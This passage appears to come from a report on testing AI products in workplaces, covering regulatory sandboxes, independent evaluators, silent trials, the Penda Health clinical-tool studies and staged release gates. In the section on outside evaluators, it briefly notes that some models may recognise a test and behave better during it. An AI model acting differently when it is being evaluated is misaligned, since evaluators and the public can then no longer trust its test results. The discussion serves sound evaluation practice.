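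The first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in late 2025. Eight more firms, among them Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their uses include investment guidance, money-laundering checks, and payments made by AI agents. Testing should finish by the end of the year, and the FCA has promised an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). Until then, outsiders can learn more from the consultation than from the trials. Respondents wanted the scheme kept separate from the FCA's ordinary supervision, presumably because a firm will be less frank about a fault if what it says could lead to a penalty.

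In 2023 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took part in a pilot sandbox that tested arguments rather than products. The participants were nuclear licensees, contractors and regulators, according to an edited version of the project's report in the magazine Operations Engineer. Industry members drafted a mock safety case for an imagined AI system that would help find defects in a plant's structures. Human inspectors, with help from models, now have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect.

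The group concluded that the user should assume the AI component fails wherever a failure would have significant consequences. If the AI misses a defect with probability a, and an independent check misses it with probability b, both miss it with probability ab. Assuming the AI fails means setting a to 1, which leaves b, so the rest of the plant has to be safe enough without the AI. This helps any builder whose supplier won't disclose its test results, because the safety argument no longer depends on them. The drawback is that the builder can't count the AI's performance towards the safety case, however good it is. ONR also thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as a main argument for the components that matter most to safety.

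The project was a single pilot. ONR has since commissioned further work from Adelard, including a route map for adopting AI in the industry. A mock safety case needs no product, data or customers, so a team in another sector could copy the exercise in a few workshops.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments gave national authorities until 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

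A developer that meets the entry criteria agrees on a plan with the authority and tests its system for a limited time before selling it. If the developer follows the plan in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act, although the developer remains liable for harm to other people. The developer can use the authority's final report as evidence that it complies with the Act. Because the deadline is a year later, many developers will have no national sandbox to apply to for some time.

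The EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. It would cover systems that the Office supervises, including those whose maker also developed the underlying model. A small firm that buys its model from a supplier would probably have to apply to a national sandbox instead, even though it has a greater need to find out what the supplier has tested.

### Outside evaluators

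In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that such evaluators can bring specialised knowledge and think of tests that a system's makers have missed. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called their results among the best evidence available on the safety of AI models.

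The science of evaluation has serious limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation. A product built for a sector is at least one step beyond the bare model. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Using cases from real customers' messages makes a test harder to recognise.

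Evaluators often get too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work to fit the time. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames AI companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator who refuses their terms gets no access.

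Payment can threaten an evaluator's independence, and so can other ties to the company it evaluates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, but it disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. In September, Anthropic chose Accenture for the field's first "embedded" evaluation. The evaluators will have access much like an employee's, which should let them see more than SecureBio could in four days. But Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products, and neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict.

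A rule against all connections would leave few competent evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosure helps readers judge a result, but it doesn't remove the incentive to favour the developer. An evaluator has less to fear from an unwelcome finding if it receives a fixed fee before testing starts. It is better still if the deployer or a trade body pays, because neither makes the product.

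An evaluation's independence depends as much on who chooses the test cases as on who pays for it. A developer who supplies the test questions can leave out the ones its product fails without altering any results. The MHRA report argues that data used to compare products for a regulator must be independent of the manufacturer's development. Nobody has settled who would own and maintain such data.

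A developer who can withhold results can mislead the public even when every evaluator is honest, because hiring several evaluators has the same effect as retesting until a version passes. If a bad product has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one evaluator's test, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing at least one of four independent evaluators' tests. The developer can then publish only the favourable report. To prevent this, somebody outside the company has to register each evaluation before it starts.

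### How close a partnership should be

A close partner gives the developer access to records and workplaces it could not otherwise see. Engineers learn of problems in hours instead of months and can adapt the product to the work. OpenAI's partnership with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, allowed it to run a trial that few developers could have arranged alone. Without early access, a developer can miss problems like those at the Thai eye clinics.

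Critics worry about capture, meaning that a partner comes to share the developer's interests. A pharmacy owner who has spent a year helping to design an assistant, and told the local paper about it, will be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. The usual reply is to have the partner's staff help build and correct the assistant, while people who had no part in its design decide whether it passes. A large hospital group can fill both roles with its own staff, but a small pharmacy would need someone from outside.

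Failures in a partnership can also go unreported. If a hospital quietly stops using a product after three bad months, the next hospital learns nothing from it. The Airlock did publish the disappointing result for TORTUS's safeguard along with the good ones, but a regulator ran that scheme and had promised reports from the start. A private partnership needs a clause that commits it to publishing reports.

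The hardest objection to answer is that good partners are unusual. The Airlock took 11 of 87 applicants in its first two phases, and it required them to have money, data and a workable plan. Barclays has specialists who can spot a faulty model, while a small lender may have one person who also handles other IT work. A developer should still start with a capable partner, because its staff are more likely to catch dangerous mistakes. But the developer should not present the results as what any customer can expect. It should list everything the partner contributed, such as a data engineer or an extra pharmacist, and repeat the test at a site without any of those resources.

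Working closely with partners greatly helps a developer find faults, but it also makes it harder to judge whether any remain. A developer should therefore work as closely as it can with its partners while the product is changing, and have someone outside the partnership judge the version it intends to release.

### Clauses to look for

A reviewer who reads the agreements before the test results will know which results could be missing. There is reason to worry if nobody has agreed to a clause that:

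- gives the builder access to the workplace at its busiest and the deployer access to the full logs
- keeps the secret test cases out of the builder's hands and out of any training data
- names the version of the model and sets a period of notice for changes, backed by a matching promise from the model supplier
- assigns each hazard to a company that must test it on the finished product
- sets a deadline for incident reports in both directions and names the person who tells the regulator
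- lets the person on duty stop the system without permission or penalty
- fixes the evaluator's fee, access and number of working days in advance, and leaves the choice of cases to the evaluator
- allows the deployer and the evaluator to publish bad results after a short, fixed delay
- requires a public report if the partnership ends early
- states which company pays when someone is harmed, and requires enough insurance to cover it

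## Testing in the workplace: silent trials and controlled trials

Once a pharmacy has agreed to share its live messages, the developer can start a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The assistant drafts a reply to each message as it arrives, and specialists later compare these hidden drafts with the answers the pharmacists sent. In a controlled trial, only some of the staff, usually chosen at random, get the assistant. Researchers then compare the two groups' work or the health of their customers.

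### A silent trial of a kidney model

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe testing a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. Most of these kidneys recover on their own, but doctors often can't tell which ones will, so infants go through years of scans and sometimes painful tests. From August to December 2020, the clinic treated its patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit.

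The model's area under the curve fell from 0.90 on the hospital's older images to 0.50 on the new ones, which is no better than guessing. It had marked every kidney as blocked, so it missed no blockages, and counting only missed cases would have hidden the failure.

The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the area only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the area to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and, because they had used these images to repair it, ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, where the area was at least 0.91.

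A silent trial can also show how many alerts staff would face. In the second trial, one version of the model caught 97 per cent of the 75 blocked kidneys but cleared only 54 per cent of the 636 others. It would therefore have raised about 365 alerts, one in five of them correct. The researchers also found that a new user could get a prediction from the software in under a minute.

They then checked subgroups, and the model caught more than 90 per cent of blockages in every subgroup that had any. But only six of the blocked kidneys belonged to girls. The model caught all six, but that result is still compatible with missing up to 39 per cent of blockages in girls, so the trial can't rule out a serious gap between girls and boys.

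Similarly, a month's silent trial at the pharmacy would show fairly accurately how many false alarms to expect, but it would include only about 20 emergencies, too few to measure the miss rate. The team would still have to estimate that rate mainly from its test cases.

A silent trial is also easier to get approved than a trial that changes what staff do. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial in which radiologists could not see the AI system's output. Local governance teams could approve the trial as a service evaluation, and the hospital used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies usually qualify for faster ethics review, but reviewers must first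 decide whether the system is a medical device.

### The case for local evaluation

Pharmacists don't see the assistant's output in a silent trial, so the trial won't show whether they would ignore a good draft, send a bad one, or stop looking at customers' records because they expect the assistant to do it. It also won't show whether a warning would arrive before the pharmacist had told the customer what to do.

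Researchers often test even less in silent trials than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers articles from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 its search found, 75 described a silent trial. Most reported the area under the curve or similar measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the output against the findings of clinicians on site, and the articles reported relatively little about how people would work with the system. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said some trials used measures with no clinical value. *Nature Health* had published the review by then, and there were still no formal guidelines for silent trials.

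An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is writing some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue that hospitals lack evidence of how AI products perform on their own premises. They want silent trials to cover data security, alert thresholds, fairness to local patients and the fit with existing work, as well as accuracy. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, hopes silent trials will become mandatory in medicine.

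The kidney model is a good example of why local evaluation is needed, because file formats differ between hospitals and have nothing to do with medicine. McCradden co-authored both that paper and the review, so much of the case comes from one circle of researchers. It also rests mostly on examples. The case would be stronger if someone compared the number of problems found after release at hospitals that ran silent trials and at similar hospitals that didn't. A small clinic may have nobody to run a silent trial, so requiring one could keep useful products out.

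### AI Consult and the safety audit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. They treat almost every kind of illness, often without a doctor to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built a tool called AI Consult to catch the officers' mistakes.

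In the first version, released in February 2024, an officer had to click a button to ask for feedback on a patient's record. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1, for actively harmful, to 5, for outstanding. The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and one record had too little detail to judge. None of the advice was unsafe. But officers used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and the auditors saw many cases where officers had not acted on sound advice.

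The second version, released in January 2025, checked every visit automatically. It sent the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed the result as a traffic light. Green meant no concerns, and yellow offered advice that the officer could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the officer had to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still made the decision.

### What the designers learned from officers

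Much of the design work concerned when to check the notes. Penda first considered doing it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The final version checked the notes whenever the officer finished one section and moved to another. In early tests, closing a red alert counted as moving on, so it triggered another check of half-written notes and often another red alert.

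The threshold for a red alert also had to suit the clinics. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always triggered one, because an officer can't choose tests safely without them. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable in principle, but there were so many that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda made that rule more lenient. It also added a green tick, because officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

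Penda's staff then shadowed officers at every clinic and found that, with so many officers using the tool at once, answers arrived long after they were needed. The officers had known about the delay all along, and it was the kind of tacit knowledge that people share as soon as somebody watches or asks. Engineers rebuilt the software to answer in less than three seconds on average. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even instant alerts would have come too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

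### The "left in red" rate

Penda gave the second version to half of its officers and ran it in shadow mode for the others, so it could compare the alerts one group saw with those the other would have seen. Its main measure was the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one section was red. A high rate could mean that officers had not seen the alerts, had not read them, or had decided to ignore them.

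In the first month, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing officers the alerts made little difference. Penda then told each officer their own rate and how it ranked against their colleagues', and a respected colleague at each clinic coached the others. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, in the group that could see alerts. Korom and colleagues think the officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have learned which phrases did not trigger alerts.

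Independent physicians graded some of the visits to check whether a red alert indicated a real problem. They found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the tool's final treatment alert was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green. For laboratory tests and scans, error rates were similar across the three colours, at 29, 33 and 31 per cent respectively. Penda could therefore use the treatment alerts as a rough guide to quality, but not the alerts about tests and scans.

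### The first Penda study

The study ran in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The main analysis starts in March, when the coaching began. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

Officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors had been only 4 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

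Treatment errors fell by 21.5 per cent when GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead of physicians, and by 19.1 per cent when o3, another OpenAI model, graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that AI Consult had already pushed officers to write the kind of notes a language model rates highly, which is a reason for caution. The two models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other, but the models could still share a bias that exaggerated the improvement.

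The physicians also saw only the notes. An officer who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks careless in the notes, and a tool that reminds him to record it will seem to have improved his care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The 32 per cent fall in history-taking errors probably reflects both better questions and fuller notes.

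Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40 per cent of patients had responded.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. The tool's advice did not cause harm in any of them, but two patients died after it had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the comparison group and couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen in the first month by an officer who should have been able to see the alerts, but the software was not yet displaying them reliably. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

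The planners of a silent trial should decide beforehand what happens if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in immediate danger. Showing staff every alert would end the trial, and an untested system may be wrong most of the time. A reasonable rule is to have a clinician outside the treating team who watches for a few signs that are quick to confirm, such as low oxygen, and can call the ward.

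### The randomised trial

A separate team then ran a trial of AI Consult to measure its effect on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 of the 103 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Randomly assigning patients instead would have made the comparison less reliable, because an officer who had seen a warning about one child's fever would remember it when treating the next child without the tool.

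Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know which officers had it, decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital and death. It also included wrong prescriptions and missed diagnoses, so the measure mixes patients' health with the quality of their care.

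Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this odds ratio means about 23 per cent fewer failures, but the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

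The panel again rated the paperwork more highly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70 per cent higher with the tool. But counts of officers' actions showed little change. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure, or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the comparisons could have missed a modest improvement.

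### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours it. This can happen when patients in the two groups attend different clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mild cases | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
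| Clinic with serious cases | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its overall results look worse because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic with serious cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

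The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the tool and 90 saw officers with it, while at Zimmerman 401 saw officers without it and 1,088 saw officers with it. The paper's main text doesn't explain the reversal, but the uneven mix of clinics is the most likely reason. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

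The adjusted figure is better, because the main analysis had to allow for clinics and officers. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment is a reason for caution, particularly when chance could explain both results.

### How rare failures weaken a trial

Only 196 of the trial's more than 9,000 patients had a treatment failure, and the two groups' totals differed by 8. If the tool had no effect, each group would have about 98 failures on average, and chance alone would often make the totals differ by 14 or more.

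Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The usual correction, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The planners expected about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only 0.006. Even with that slight similarity, 9,000 patients provide only as much information as about 6,000 unrelated ones.

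Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. If the true fall was to 1.5 per cent, close to their best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, assuming the same design effect. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 32,000 patients.

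The failure rate without the tool was 2 per cent, as the planners had assumed, although the paper says that failures were less common than expected. The trial lacked power because it was designed to detect too large an effect. The paper also concludes that large benefits are unlikely. The confidence interval does make a halving of failures unlikely, but a 40 per cent fall would still fit the data.

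Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Nobody coached officers in using the tool or rewarded them for using it, and the first study had found little improvement in treatment without coaching. That study ended only four days before the trial began, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept the habits they learned from it.

### A clean audit and 1,000 red alerts

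The trial's panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 (3.1 per cent) and unsafe and inappropriate in 11 (1.1 per cent). Penda's audit of the first version had found nothing unsafe in 99 usable cases.

The two results are compatible. If 1.1 per cent of advice is unsafe, the chance that 99 random cases contain none is 0.989^99, or about 33 per cent. The audit could only show that the rate was probably below 3 per cent, by the 3/n rule. The absence of milder problems in the audit is harder to explain. If 4.2 per cent of the advice had been at least somewhat unsafe, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been only about 1.4 per cent.

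Part of the explanation may be that the reviews covered different things. The audit sampled feedback that officers had asked for, while the trial's panel looked only at red alerts, where the tool was most critical and had the most chances to be wrong. The underlying software had also changed. Penda's own staff did the audit, whereas outside physicians reviewed the alerts. Nobody has graded both versions on the same cases, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

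A rate of 1.1 per cent can still mean a lot of unsafe advice. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If a third of them produce a red alert and the panel's sample was typical, officers will see unsafe advice in nearly 1,500 visits a year and will have to recognise it each time.

The panel thought officers' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they must have not fully followed it in at least 521 of the unjustified cases. Since most of the advice was good, the most common mistake was probably to ignore some of it.

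The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but according to its discussion, the trial was too small to detect rare harm and can't show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

### The Nigerian study

A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested how staff respond to AI advice without letting it affect patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, covers 660 visits to two private clinics. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then wrote a second version after receiving feedback from a language model. Neither plan was used. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests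 for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

The health workers said that the feedback helped them give better care in 95 per cent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54 per cent. But the physicians who had met the patients found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans, and that share fell by only about one percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine that the patient needed, but the number of pointless tests rose.

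The laboratory results agreed with the physicians. After reading the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection. About 11 per cent of the patients in the anaemia comparison had abnormal results. The health workers' original and revised plans would both have missed nearly all of these patients. The physicians missed nearly all of them too, so their grades are not a perfect standard.

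Three academic doctors then graded the plans of 59 patients from the written records alone. They thought the feedback had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The clinic's physicians graded the plans for the same patients and saw a fall of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the difference between the two groups seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the physicians may have doubted that a patient they had met would keep up more aggressive treatment. The 59 cases were also unusual, because the researchers picked those with high or sharply changed harm ratings.

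The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. A safety case that relies on staff to filter out bad advice needs evidence that they can do so. These workers knew their plans would not be used, so they may have taken less care than usual.

Asking the wrong questions was part of the problem, since no tool can give feedback on a symptom that nobody recorded. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

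### Who paid for, ran and graded the studies

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues | Abaluck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | OpenAI | Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation and World Bank |
| Who ran it | Penda and OpenAI | Mainly Kenyan and British researchers, with Penda | Mainly academics and a World Bank economist, with EHA Clinics |
| Ties to the product or the clinics | Penda built the tool on OpenAI's model | OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice to build the tool, and two authors hold Penda stock options | One author works for EHA Clinics |
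| Who graded | 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians | Physicians at the clinics, plus three academic doctors for 59 patients |
| What they graded | Notes | Notes, and summaries of patients' health after the visit | Plans for patients they had examined, while the academics saw records only |
| Quality of care | 13% fewer treatment errors | Better notes and plans | Little or no improvement, according to those who had met the patients |
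| Patients' health | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not measured, because the tool never affected treatment |

The independent trial also found better notes and plans, so OpenAI's involvement is not enough to explain the improvement in the first study. The information available to graders seems to matter more. In Nigeria, graders who read only the records found a larger improvement than graders who had met the same patients. But the clinics, staff and prompts differed too much between the two countries to conclude that physicians who met Penda's patients would have found as little improvement. The Nigerian paper has also not been peer reviewed.

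### When better work is enough, and when to measure health

*AI as an intervention* argues that the ideal evaluation of a medical AI system measures the outcomes that matter to patients, and that any other measure has to be justified by its connection to those outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question what the right measure is for a general tool. Measuring outcomes for one disease gives too little information about a tool that covers all of them, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths.

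Requiring proof of better health before every release would keep many useful tools from patients. Showing that a tool improves a step in the work is enough if earlier research has linked that step to people's health, somebody has checked that the step happened, and staff would notice the tool's mistakes in time to correct them. For example, checking for allergies before giving penicillin is known to protect patients, so a hospital needs to show that nurses check more often with the tool than without it, which an observer on the ward can count without a new trial of the check itself.

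Better notes alone don't meet this standard. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so the notes would improve even if the officers treated everyone as before. Penda can still reasonably keep the tool, because officers make the decisions, only a small share of the advice was unsafe, and the model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial. But nobody has shown that the tool helps patients recover better, and a supplier should not claim that it does.

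A developer needs evidence about patients' health if the tool replaces a person's judgement, if its mistakes could stay hidden for months, or if it takes time or money away from other patients. In the first Penda study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. If that difference held everywhere, a network with 1,000 visits a day would need another 57 hours of officers' time each day, and patients would wait longer. In the later trial, visits took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have been temporary, or the two teams may have measured visit length differently.

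Measures of health need checking too. At Penda, 12.3 per cent of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues think some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. A developer who counted every patient who didn't seek care elsewhere as a success would reward prescribing needless antibiotics.

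One way to deal with rare events is to measure something about the patient that occurs more often. For example, the pharmacy could phone customers who take methotrexate a week after they write in and ask how many tablets they have taken. Another way is to collect the evidence during the release. A network that intends to give every clinic the tool can draw lots for the order, compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting, and make the result one of the release gates for the next group. Penda handles about 32,000 visits a month, which is the number that a large enough trial would have needed. Paying people to phone the patients afterwards would be harder to arrange.

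## Releasing in stages and controlling later changes

Even a good workplace trial is usually too small to measure rare failures, so the first months of ordinary use are also a test. A staged release keeps that test small at first by starting with few users or easy conditions. The system moves to more users or harder conditions only after passing release gates, which are criteria the team set in advance.

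### What a team can stage

The most obvious way to stage a release is to limit the number of users. Penda, for example, first gave the automatic version of AI Consult to half of its clinical officers. A developer can also start with users who are good at spotting mistakes, such as its own staff, or with easy conditions, such as quiet weekday mornings. It can have a person check every output at first and only a sample later. It can also let the system do more on its own over time, so that an assistant that drafts answers this year might send the simplest ones next year.

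It is best to change one of these at a time. If the pharmacy's owner adds eleven shops and drops the pharmacist's check in the same week, and errors rise, she won't know which change to reverse.

Each stage needs an entry condition, a measure that somebody watches, a stop rule and a way back. The stop rule names the event that makes the team halt or narrow the service. The way back sets out what people do in the meantime and what has to happen before the service resumes. For the pharmacy assistant, a plan might look like this:

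| Stage | Entry condition | Measure watched | Stop rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacy on weekdays, with a pharmacist checking every draft | The assistant passes all 300 emergency test cases and a month's silent trial | Serious errors, found by a second pharmacist who rereads every draft | A dangerous answer reaches a customer | Pharmacists write all the answers until the team has fixed the cause |
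| Saturdays as well | No more than 2 serious errors in 1,000 weekday drafts | The share of planted errors that pharmacists catch when busy | They catch fewer than 9 in 10 | Weekdays only, until a smaller Saturday workload brings the share back up |
| A dozen pharmacies | Pharmacists catch at least 57 of 60 planted errors on Saturdays | Serious errors at each pharmacy | Two errors of the same kind in a week | The affected pharmacies go back to rereading every draft |
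| The assistant sends simple answers itself | 30,000 drafts of simple answers without a serious error | A daily sample, which a pharmacist reads the same day | One serious error | Pharmacists check every answer until the assistant meets the entry condition again |

In a staged release, the results from one group decide whether the next group gets access. A waiting list also lets people in gradually, but a company with only a waiting list admits another thousand people when it has enough servers or support staff, whatever happened to the first thousand. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but it doesn't test anything. A reviewer can ask which result would have kept the next group out, and conclude that the company has only a waiting list if nobody can name one.

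### How many clean uses a gate needs

Suppose the dozen pharmacies receive 200 simple questions a day between them. The owner will let the assistant answer these on its own if it makes a serious error no more than once in 10,000 uses. By the 3/n rule, the team needs 30,000 uses without a serious error, which takes 150 days. If the team finds one serious error, the upper bound on the error rate becomes about 4.74/n, so it needs 47,400 uses in total, or 237 days. A second error raises the total to about 63,000 uses, or 315 days.

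Extending the count after an error gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of an error-free run of 30,000. If the team will also accept one error in 47,400, the chance of passing at either point rises to about 7.6 per cent. That may be tolerable, but the team should decide on the extension before it starts counting.

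The gate can also fail good systems. An assistant that makes one serious error in 30,000 uses has a third of the error rate the owner allows, but it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first 150 days without a serious error.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every error. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, a clean count of 30,000 supports a rate of only 1 in 5,000.

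The count of failure-free uses restarts when the model changes, because the earlier uses were of different software. If the supplier replaces the model every 90 days, no version will get past 18,000 uses. Even without failures, that many uses would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 6,000.

Errors that occur together weaken the evidence further. If a fault in the pharmacies' records made every answer wrong for a whole day, the number of clean days would matter more than the number of clean uses. 150 clean days are compatible with one bad day in 50, which would average one wrong answer in 50, or 200 times the tolerable rate.

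### When the wait is impractical

Few firms will wait 237 days for each version. They can shorten the wait by adding sites, and with ten times as many pharmacies the count would take 15 days. But all 15 days would fall in one season, and a fault in shared software would affect every pharmacy at once.

They can also keep the human check and measure two easier rates, which are how often the assistant makes a serious error and how often pharmacists catch one. If the assistant makes a serious error in 1 draft in 500 and pharmacists catch 95 per cent of those errors, about 1 answer in 10,000 reaches a customer with a serious error. Showing the first rate takes 1,500 drafts with no serious error, or about eight days, and showing the second takes 60 planted errors, all caught by pharmacists. The combined estimate is valid only if pharmacists catch real errors as often as planted ones, and it applies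 only to a service that keeps the pharmacist.

After a model change, the team can replay old messages through both versions and have specialists read only the answers that differ in substance. If 4 per cent differ, specialists review 1,200 cases out of 30,000. But a replay can't show what a customer would have written next if the assistant had given a different answer.

Finally, a firm can accept more uncertainty and cap the number of uses. If the rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000, a cap of 500 uses keeps the expected number at 0.5 or less. Waymo limits its cars' mileage for a similar reason.

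### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has one of the longest public records of staged release. A new city is a new operating context for its cars, with different weather, road layouts and local habits, but it is not a new sector, because the task and the kinds of harm stay the same. A developer moving from offices to hospitals has more to learn and should expect to go more slowly.

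*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the first steps Waymo takes in a new place. People drive the cars by hand, and then the software drives while a trained specialist sits in the car and can take over. Before removing the specialist, Waymo tests the software in thousands of simulated scenarios that call for immediate braking or steering, and compares it with a simulated human driver. Each time a specialist takes control, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise to find out whether it would have hit anything.

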